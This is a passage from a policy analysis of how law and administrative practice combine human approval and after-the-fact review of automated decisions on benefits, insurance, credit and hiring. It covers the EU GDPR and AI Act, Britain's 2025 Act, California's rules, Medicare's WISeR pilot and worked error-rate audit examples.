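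The judgment doesn't specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score to be covered. A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores is clearly covered, but one that refuses 60 after looking at their income and savings may not be. The reasoning is also hard to extend to software that only selects people for investigation. In the Dutch childcare cases, where officials made the final decision, a parent would have had to argue that the investigation was itself a significant effect. The AP gives that argument some support by warning that a request for more information can significantly affect the person who receives it.

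### What counts as a person deciding

Article 22 would have little effect if a signature counted as oversight. In a passage the AP quotes, European guidelines on the article require oversight of the decision to be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture".

According to the AP, an assessor should consider all the relevant facts, including any the software did not have. If the organisation does not make this possible, the decision may still count as solely automated. In one of the AP's examples, a misplaced comma makes a sum look fraudulently large, but a human would quickly recognise the typing error. In another, software draws the wrong conclusion from an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected.

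Michigan's investigators would probably have failed this test because they followed the same logic trees as the software. Cigna's doctors probably would have too, if they really signed denials without looking at the records.

The AP also describes an insurance intermediary that tells its assessors not to decide in policyholders' favour too often. Their review would not be a fair check even if they had every document and plenty of time. This part of the test is harder to enforce than a minimum reading time, because such an instruction may never be written down.

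The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, lists measures for human intervention that an organisation can verify. Operators' job descriptions should state that they may override the system. Operators should also be able to halt it without risk of reprisal if they suspect a fault that affects many cases. Each should have a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks while reviewing. For high-stakes decisions, such as withdrawing funds, at least two people should review the case independently, and the organisation should establish in advance who decides if they disagree.

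The checklist also covers whether organisations measure what their operators do. Organisations can introduce false cases and record how many the operators notice, or test how well operators decide without the software. Such tests reveal more than a count of overrides because, as the law firm DLA Piper points out in *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), almost no overrides may mean that the system is excellent or that operators rely on it too much.

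For retrospective review, the checklist calls for accessible appeals, an investigation of the root cause after a failure, and regular sampling of decisions, for example 10% of them. At that rate, an agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year would have to read 10,000, far more than it needs to find a common error.

The EDPS wrote the checklist for EU institutions, which have their own version of the GDPR, and does not offer it as a test of compliance. An organisation could meet every item and still break the law, but if it met few of them, it would have trouble showing that its staff had made the decisions.

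### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on data and technology. For automated decisions, the main change concerns the exception for those "necessary for a contract". Data protection authorities have read this strictly, so a bank cannot call automation necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. Under the proposal, the bank could rely on the exception even if an employee could have made the same decision.

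European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-liberties groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions (EDRi 2026). It was more satisfied with an early compromise among the member states, which appeared to drop that structural change, according to its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

The change to the contract exception lasted longer. A June draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But it also explains that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could make it. If several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should choose the least intrusive one.

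If this became law, some lenders could move from involving a person before the decision to offering one afterwards. Benefits agencies would gain little, because they do not normally act under a contract with the claimant.

None of this is in force. The member states settled their position on 21 October 2026, and Parliament is expected to settle its own in February, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. A June draft from two parliamentary committees largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The law firm Freshfields expects an agreement in the first half of 2027. Until then, the existing Article 22 applies.

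### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and its high-risk list includes those that public authorities use to grant, reduce, stop or reclaim essential benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by understanding their limits, disregarding their outputs and interrupting them. As DLA Piper explains, Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

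These articles do not generally require anyone to approve each decision. In Baum and Laux's terms, a switch can be enough. The Act requires a gate only when software identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities on the ground that this would be disproportionate.

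Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can afterwards ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, it also covers decisions in which a human took a real part. But it only entitles the affected person to an explanation, so she needs another right to have the decision changed.

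The explanation may also be unreliable. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, points out that organisations can explain complex models only by approximating how they work, and that the approximations become less reliable as the models become more complex. He would limit full automation to models simple enough to trace. That would make errors easier to contest, though not necessarily rarer. Anyone could have traced the rules used in MiDAS, but most of the people accused never saw them.

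The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 but were postponed by a separate part of the Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety laws. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk list, so it is unlikely to help many people before then.

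Some benefit claimants will wait longer for the Act's protections. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply, unless they significantly change a system's design sooner. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) still lists this deadline.

The AI Act may also not cover the kind of software that did the most damage in Michigan and Australia. Its definition of AI is not meant to include systems that only follow rules written by people, and both MiDAS and Robodebt averaged wages by a fixed rule. Article 22 does not exclude such systems, since it applies to any automated processing of personal data.

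### Britain's change of starting point

Britain kept the GDPR, including Article 22, after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with four new ones, which took effect on 5 February 2026. An organisation may now make significant decisions by software alone without first showing that an exception applies. It still needs a lawful reason to use the data, and it must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

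The older restriction still applies to decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. An organisation can automate these only with explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and either the law authorises the decision or a contract makes it necessary. The same agency can therefore face different rules for different decisions. A decision on disability benefit falls under the stricter rule because it uses medical information, but a demand for repayment based only on a claimant's wages would not, even if she received the same benefit.

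A decision is solely automated under the Act if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. Ministers can set by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful and which effects count as significant.

The government argued that the old rules were unclear and discouraged organisations from using automation responsibly, and that the safeguards would protect people in the cases that matter. This argument has some merit. If a lender's software approves most applications correctly within seconds, a compulsory human check delays many people to help a few. In the earlier model of approval and review, delaying correct decisions was one of the largest drawbacks of prior approval.

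Critics such as the Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation, replied that the change moves the burden from organisations, which previously had to justify automating a decision, to individuals, who now have to notice the decision, suspect that it is wrong and ask for a human to review it. They also objected that ministers could weaken the protections through regulations, which Parliament examines much less closely than a bill.

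The low appeal rates in American health insurance support the critics on the first point. If 1,000 people receive a wrong automated refusal and 10% ask for human intervention, 900 refusals stand however good the reviewers are. But the old rule may not have worked better in practice, because a company could comply by hiring someone to approve every automated decision. In this example, which rule protects people better depends on whether the person who reviewed decisions beforehand caught more than one error in ten.

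### An appeal instead of an opt-out in California

The United States has no general federal right to a human decision. California's privacy agency has written rules for larger businesses that use automated technology and personal information to make significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. The rules took effect in January 2026, and a business that already used such technology must comply by 1 January 2027.

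The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person's involvement exempts a decision only if that person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. This test is close to the European one, and a doctor or clerk who signs off decisions in batches would not meet it.

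Under California's rules, a business must normally notify consumers in advance and let them opt out of the automated process. But it need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who considers the information they submit and can overturn the decision. The business can thus choose between a safeguard before the decision and one after it. Businesses will probably prefer the appeal, since few people are likely to use it.

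For someone looking for a flat, the right to opt out of an automated decision is more useful than the right to appeal it. If she opts out, a person considers her application while the flat is still available, but by the time she wins an appeal, the landlord may have let it to someone else.

For some decisions about hiring, college admission, work assignments and pay, a business does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if the technology works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Software can meet those conditions and still misread the employment history of a job applicant, who may have neither option.

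The federal labour department's guidance on unemployment insurance, which Michigan broke, is stricter on fraud findings than California's rules, because it requires staff to make every such finding. It gives people less protection against findings of overpayment without fraud. A person wrongly told to repay $5,000 without a fraud penalty may be in almost as much trouble as someone wrongly accused of fraud, but she has to respond before anyone looks at her case.

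### Does an appeal stop the decision?

A right to appeal protects people much better if the decision is on hold until the appeal is resolved. Lawyers call this suspensive effect, and it makes an appeal close to delayed effect.

Neither Article 22 nor the British Act requires a decision to wait while someone reviews it. That depends on other law, and European countries have chosen opposite defaults. In Germany, an objection or a court action against an official decision normally suspends it. Taxes are one exception, and an agency can also order immediate enforcement if it explains in writing why the matter cannot wait. In the Netherlands, an objection or court action normally does not suspend the decision, as the childcare cases showed. Parents in those cases could ask a judge for temporary relief only by bringing a separate case.

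In Germany, an objection does not suspend a job centre's decision to stop or reduce a jobseeker's basic income, but it normally does suspend a demand to repay money already paid. A court can change either result in a particular case.

Suppose software wrongly decides that a woman must repay €4,800, and the agency plans to deduct €200 a month from her benefit. She objects immediately and wins after 12 months.

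| | Objection suspends recovery | Objection does not suspend recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from her before she wins | €0 | €2,400 |
| Taken if she wins after 6 months instead | €0 | €1,200 |
| Returned when she wins | Nothing to return | Everything taken |

She has the same right to appeal in both systems, and she wins in both. But if she has only €500 in savings, the deductions use it up in the third month and she may start to miss her rent. A better chance of winning would not help her, because she wins anyway. Halving the wait would still leave her without €1,200 that she was entitled to, so only suspending the deductions until her appeal is decided would prevent the harm.

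It also changes who loses by delay. The agency loses nothing from a slow tribunal if recovery continues, because it holds her money in the meantime, but it has a reason to want the case decided if recovery stops.

Suspension also lets people who do owe money postpone paying. Suppose 100 people object, of whom 40 are right. Suspension would stop the agency from wrongly taking €96,000 from those 40 during the year, but it would also delay collection of €144,000 from the other 60 by a year. Those 60 would still owe the money, so the agency would lose much less than €144,000. If a tenth proved unrecoverable, it would lose €14,400. Suspension would also encourage more people to object, as Justice Powell expected in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, and this could lengthen the queue for everyone.

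Suspension doesn't protect people who never object. In Germany, people normally have one month to object, after which the agency can begin to collect. Someone who misses the letter is therefore as exposed to collection as the people who never saw their notices from MiDAS.

Suspending a repayment demand also does not help someone whose current benefit has stopped. A German jobseeker in that position has to persuade a court to restore the payments while she waits, and she may need the money before the court can rule. American constitutional law is stricter on this point, since *Goldberg v. Kelly* requires the chance of a hearing before welfare ends.

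## How can approval and review be combined?

An organisation can require approval only for decisions where a mistake would do the most harm, and let other decisions take effect at once. It can also use review to find the errors that approvers miss.

### Software that may grant but not refuse

Under one common arrangement, software may grant a request by itself, but a person must approve any refusal. Most people get an answer immediately, and staff spend their time on cases where someone could be denied what they asked for.

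Nobody checks the grants, and a wrong one can still hurt the recipient. If software overpays a woman by $900, the agency may demand the money back after she has spent it.

The rule also gives little protection when resources are scarce. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes software for humanitarian aid that ranks households for a person to review but is not allowed to reject any. Nobody has yet trained it on real data. If an aid agency can afford to help 1,000 households, the household ranked 5,000th gets nothing, although no one has rejected it.

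### State laws on insurance denials

California has applied this rule to health insurers since January 2025. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), an insurer's staff may approve a treatment request, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny or change one on grounds of medical necessity.

California law already provided for licensed professionals to decide such requests, according to a State Assembly analysis of SB 1120. The bill added limits on software, barring insurers from using AI tools to "deny, delay or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, as the law firm Proskauer explains in *This New Year California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*. The ban on delay matters because a patient whose request sits in a queue for three weeks goes without treatment, just as if the insurer had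 refused it.

Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2025, according to the American Medical Association. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven more.

These laws differ in how much they require of the reviewer. Nebraska's law bars insurers from basing a decision "solely" on an AI algorithm, according to a summary on Mondaq. An insurer might comply even if its doctor signs 50 denials in ten seconds. Arizona's law requires a health care provider to review each request independently before the insurer denies it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Washington's law, in force since June 2026, specifies what the reviewer must consider, including the patient's clinical history and the doctor's recommendation, as PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails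 on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* reports.

A regulator can't enforce such duties without knowing what reviewers do. Maryland requires insurers to report every quarter whether they used software in an adverse decision. From these reports, the regulator would learn where insurers use software, but not how many of the software's errors their reviewers catch.

Congress could also override some of these laws. The Trump administration has recommended a federal AI policy that would displace many state AI laws, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

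### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare has tested a similar arrangement since January 2026 in a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). It covers 13 services, including steroid injections in the spine, in six states. Doctors who want to know in advance whether traditional Medicare will pay for one of these services must ask a technology company.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, wants software to approve requests automatically wherever possible. A clinician must review every refusal, according to the agency's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

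The head of Humata Health, the contractor for Oklahoma, says its software gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval (Tahir 2026, *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, KFF Health News). Even if that is right, about one in eight of those requests has to wait.

CMS expects an answer to a request within three days, but *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports widespread delays. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that employs Cohen and sued CMS for its records, says one request went unanswered for 83 days.

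*New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report from Senator Maria Cantwell's office that is hostile to the pilot, includes a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state. In the survey, procedures that had taken about two weeks to approve now took four to eight weeks. The report also describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old housebound by back pain. The contractor denied his injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request.

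Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* reports that CMS complained to four of the six contractors in the pilot's first three months. CMS told New Jersey's contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. The contractors that replied mostly blamed the rushed start, so these delays may shrink as the pilot continues to its planned end in late 2031.

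According to EFF, two contractors together refused more than 20,000 requests in those three months, and one refused more than it approved. These counts do not show how many refusals were wrong. But an Oklahoma radiologist told Tahir that he had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, and the contractor still refused the procedure because of numbness. If his account is accurate, either no clinician reviewed the refusal or the one who did had not read the file properly.

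The contractors also have a reason to refuse requests, because they receive a share of what Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. They lose that payment if an appeal succeeds, but appeals reversed only about 2% of traditional Medicare's prior authorization denials in 2022. EFF found that low quality scores reduce a contractor's pay by just 5% to 10%. But careless refusals can cost the contractor money, because doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and the contractor pays for each new review.

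From January to June 2026, patients in the pilot's six states had 15.0% fewer spinal steroid injections than expected from the trend elsewhere, and 19.5% fewer of the other covered services, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that the researchers saw no significant change in services that don't need authorization. This suggests that the pilot caused the drop, but the researchers could not tell whether the missing treatment was wasteful or necessary. Some patients may also have been waiting for treatment.

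Requiring a clinician for every refusal does not protect patients whose requests go unanswered. Regulators could solve this by treating a request as approved if the contractor misses the three-day limit. A month before the launch, Ohio's contractor told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would automatically approve every request, not just overdue ones, until it was. Patients would not have had to wait, but the contractor would not have checked any requests.

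### Notice and time to object before money is taken

When a decision takes effect only after a delay, staff need to read only the cases that people dispute. The US Internal Revenue Service combines such a delay with automated matching, using computers to compare tax returns with the income that employers and banks report. If the figures differ and letters to the taxpayer do not settle the matter, the service must normally send a formal notice and wait 90 days before it can collect the extra tax. If the taxpayer petitions the Tax Court in that time, the service must wait until the court's decision is final.

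The service can skip the wait if it believes delay would put collection at risk, for example because the taxpayer is moving money abroad. This exception addresses the main objection to waiting and keeps the protection for other taxpayers.

As in Germany, the wait does not help people who never see the notice. An agency could reduce this weakness by not treating silence as agreement when a letter comes back or nobody opens the online message. An official would then have to approve the case before the agency took any money. Michigan's unemployment agency had several returned letters in Kristen Mendyk's case and could have used them to trigger this kind of approval.

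### Review without a second complaint

Random audits reach only people whose cases are sampled, unless the agency looks for others with the same problem. Automatic forwarding sends every case of a given type to a new reviewer.

If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds any part of its own denial on appeal, federal rules require it to forward the file to an independent reviewer under contract to Medicare. The patient doesn't have to ask. The insurer must also forward the case if it misses the deadline for deciding the appeal.

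According to KFF's figures, patients and doctors appealed about 470,000 denials in 2024, and insurers fully upheld about 91,000 of them. Under the rule, all 91,000 should have gone to the independent reviewer. On HealthCare.gov, where patients have to request an independent review, they requested one for only 4% of upheld denials. At that rate, about 3,600 of the 91,000 would have gone to an independent reviewer.

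Insurers still forward a denial to the independent reviewer only after someone appeals it. About 3.6 million Medicare Advantage denials went unappealed in 2024, and the forwarding rule did nothing for those patients. If insurers also had to forward a random 2.5% of unappealed denials, the reviewer would have about twice as many cases, and Medicare could estimate how many unappealed denials are wrong.

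The independent reviewer's reversal rate for forwarded denials is a poor measure of how well insurers decide. Insurers reverse about four-fifths of appealed denials themselves, so the reviewer mainly sees the cases in which the insurer was most confident or most stubborn.

### A trigger that restores approval

Medicare already waives prior approval for some suppliers with a good record. KFF reports that under a December 2025 rule, suppliers of certain medical equipment can be exempt from prior authorization if Medicare approves at least 90% of their requests. CMS plans a similar exemption for doctors in WISeR, with a re-evaluation after a set period.

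An overseer could treat software the same way. The software would act alone while it made few errors, but officials would have to go back to approving its decisions if audits or appeals showed too many errors.

The error rate at which this should happen follows from the earlier model of approval and review. If the harm under approval equals the harm under appeals, the error rate is:

e = (k + w) ÷ [cH − f(H − mt − r) + w]

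For the original invented agency, this is $550 divided by $13,620, or about 4%. Above that rate, approval does less harm.

The agency can't observe the error rate, so it has to estimate the rate from a sample. Suppose it audits 200 randomly chosen decisions a month. The software is normally wrong in 2% of cases, but a fault could raise this to 6%. The table shows what happens if the agency restores approval after finding a given number of errors.

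| Errors that restore approval | False alarm in a normal month | At least one false alarm in a normal year | Fault detected in its first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 21% | 94% | 98% |
| 8 or more | 5% | 46% | 92% |
| 10 or more | 0.7% | 9% | 77% |

An agency that set its threshold at eight errors in 200, which is exactly 4%, would have nearly an even chance of restoring approval unnecessarily each year. With the original figures, an unnecessary month of approval does about $2.3 million of harm, and a month's delay in responding to the fault does about $2.2 million. Since the two mistakes do nearly the same harm and most months are normal, the agency should accept missing some faults for a month to avoid frequent false alarms.

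A second sample works better than a higher threshold. If the auditor finds at least eight errors, she can draw another 200 files, and the agency can restore prior approval only if those also contain at least eight. This lowers the chance of a false alarm during a normal year to about 3%, while leaving an 84% chance of detecting the fault in its first month. When the software is working normally, the extra audit would be needed only about once every 20 months.

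An overall threshold can miss a fault that affects a small group, so the agency might set a separate threshold for each group. But if it monitored ten groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given month, it would get at least one false alarm in about 40% of months.

Appeals can prompt an extra audit, but on their own they are a poor basis for restoring prior approval. The number of successful appeals might double because the software has become worse or because a charity has started helping people to appeal.

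The agency must also keep enough trained officials to resume approving about 8,300 decisions a month at short notice. If it has dismissed them to save money, restoring approval will create a queue.

### The same test before or after the decision

An organisation may be able to use one automated test for both approval and review. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a test for software that scores job applicants. It changes an applicant's protected characteristics, such as sex, race and being over 40, to those of the favoured group. The qualifications stay the same, and the software scores the applicant again. The shift is:

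Δ = original score − new score

If a rejected applicant's new score is high enough to pass, the protected characteristics caused the rejection. One applicant in the tests failed with a score of 28.1 but would have passed with the new score of 66.3.

An employer can run the test as each decision is made and send the rejections it flags to a person before they become final. The employer can also test a few months of decisions together, which produces a list of suspicious cases and shows how often each group passes. Either way, the software must score each applicant twice. Testing each decision as it is made helps applicants more, because the job is still open, while testing in batches makes patterns easier to see.

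Barach tested the method on criminal-justice data and on census records, where income above $50,000 stood in for passing. In the census test, 0.9% of decisions were rejections caused by the protected characteristics. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts found 55% of these rejections, but finding 80% required reviewing 34% of decisions.

An employer could do better by ignoring the size of the shift and reviewing every rejection that the test turns into a pass. The employer would then find all the harmful rejections by reviewing only 0.9% of decisions, because Barach defines a harmful rejection by the same test. For the same reason, the results can't show how much discrimination the test misses. When Barach corrected every decision that the test reversed, women still passed at only 45% of the men's rate, partly because education and working hours also differed between the groups.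 Barach also had no access to a real employer's software.

A benefits agency could test for the averaging error in a similar way. It would recalculate each proposed debt as if the person had earned all the wages in weeks when she wasn't claiming. If the debt disappeared, whether she owed anything would depend entirely on when she had worked, and an official would have to find that out before the agency demanded money. The agency could run the same calculation on old debts to decide which to reopen.

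WISeR applies the same coverage rules to reviews before and after treatment. A doctor who does not request authorization can treat the patient first, and the contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. The patient gets treatment sooner, but the doctor risks not being paid.

### One staff budget spent four ways

Suppose another benefits agency makes 100,000 decisions a year. It refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly, and has 5,000 staff hours a year for checking. Officials catch 10% of errors if they spend 3 minutes on each case, 58% if they spend 28 minutes and 60% if they spend 30 minutes. Auditors, who collect evidence such as payslips, recognise 80% of errors if they spend an hour on each case.

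The table shows how many wrong refusals the agency finds, to the nearest ten. In the last column, one faulty rule causes 600 of the 1,000 errors. Officials miss those errors because they apply the rule themselves. Auditors recognise them, and the agency then reopens all 600 cases.

| How the agency uses the 5,000 hours | Minutes per case | Found if every error is separate | Found if one rule causes 600 |
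|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all 100,000 decisions | 3 | 100 | 40 |
| Approve the 10,000 refusals | 30 | 600 | 240 |
| Audit 5,000 random decisions | 60 | 40 | 620 |
| Approve the refusals and audit 300 of them | 28 and 60 | 590 | 840 |

If officials were as accurate in 3 minutes as in 30, requiring approval for every decision would find as many wrong refusals as requiring it only for refusals. It would also catch some wrong grants, which the agency would otherwise miss. If 2% of the 90,000 grants were wrong, officials would stop 180 of those 1,800 errors.

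The combination in the last row is valuable because the agency doesn't know in advance what kind of errors it has. Moving 300 hours from approval to audit finds about 10 fewer errors if there is no faulty rule and about 600 more if there is one. The table leaves out the time needed to reopen cases, and by the time an audit finds an error, the person affected will already have gone without their money.

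### When a second check weakens the first

Each additional round of review takes more checks to find each error. In the original invented agency, officials made about 33 checks for each error they caught. If a second team checked the 97,000 decisions that remained and caught 60% of the remaining errors, it would make about 81 checks for each one. It would probably need more, since the first team would already have caught the errors that were easiest to find.

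Others also pay for the checks. Hospitals in Washington state told their association that they had added staff to handle authorization requests. A CMS official told Tahir that the agency had allowed for the cost of more appeals under WISeR.

People may also become less careful if they know that someone else will check. An official may sign a doubtful refusal because the claimant can appeal, and a tribunal may assume that the official read the file before signing. If two checkers each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%. But if relying on each other reduces each one's rate to 35%, together they catch 58%, slightly less than one careful checker catches alone.

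Checkers who use the same evidence also tend to miss the same errors, so a second one may add little.

These are reasons to test any check an agency adds. The agency can plant errors at each stage to see which ones each checker catches and whether officials become less careful after it adds an audit. It can also hide the first checker's answer from the second and give the second a different source of evidence, such as a phone call to the claimant. If the second checker still finds almost nothing that the first missed, the agency would do better to give the first checker more time.
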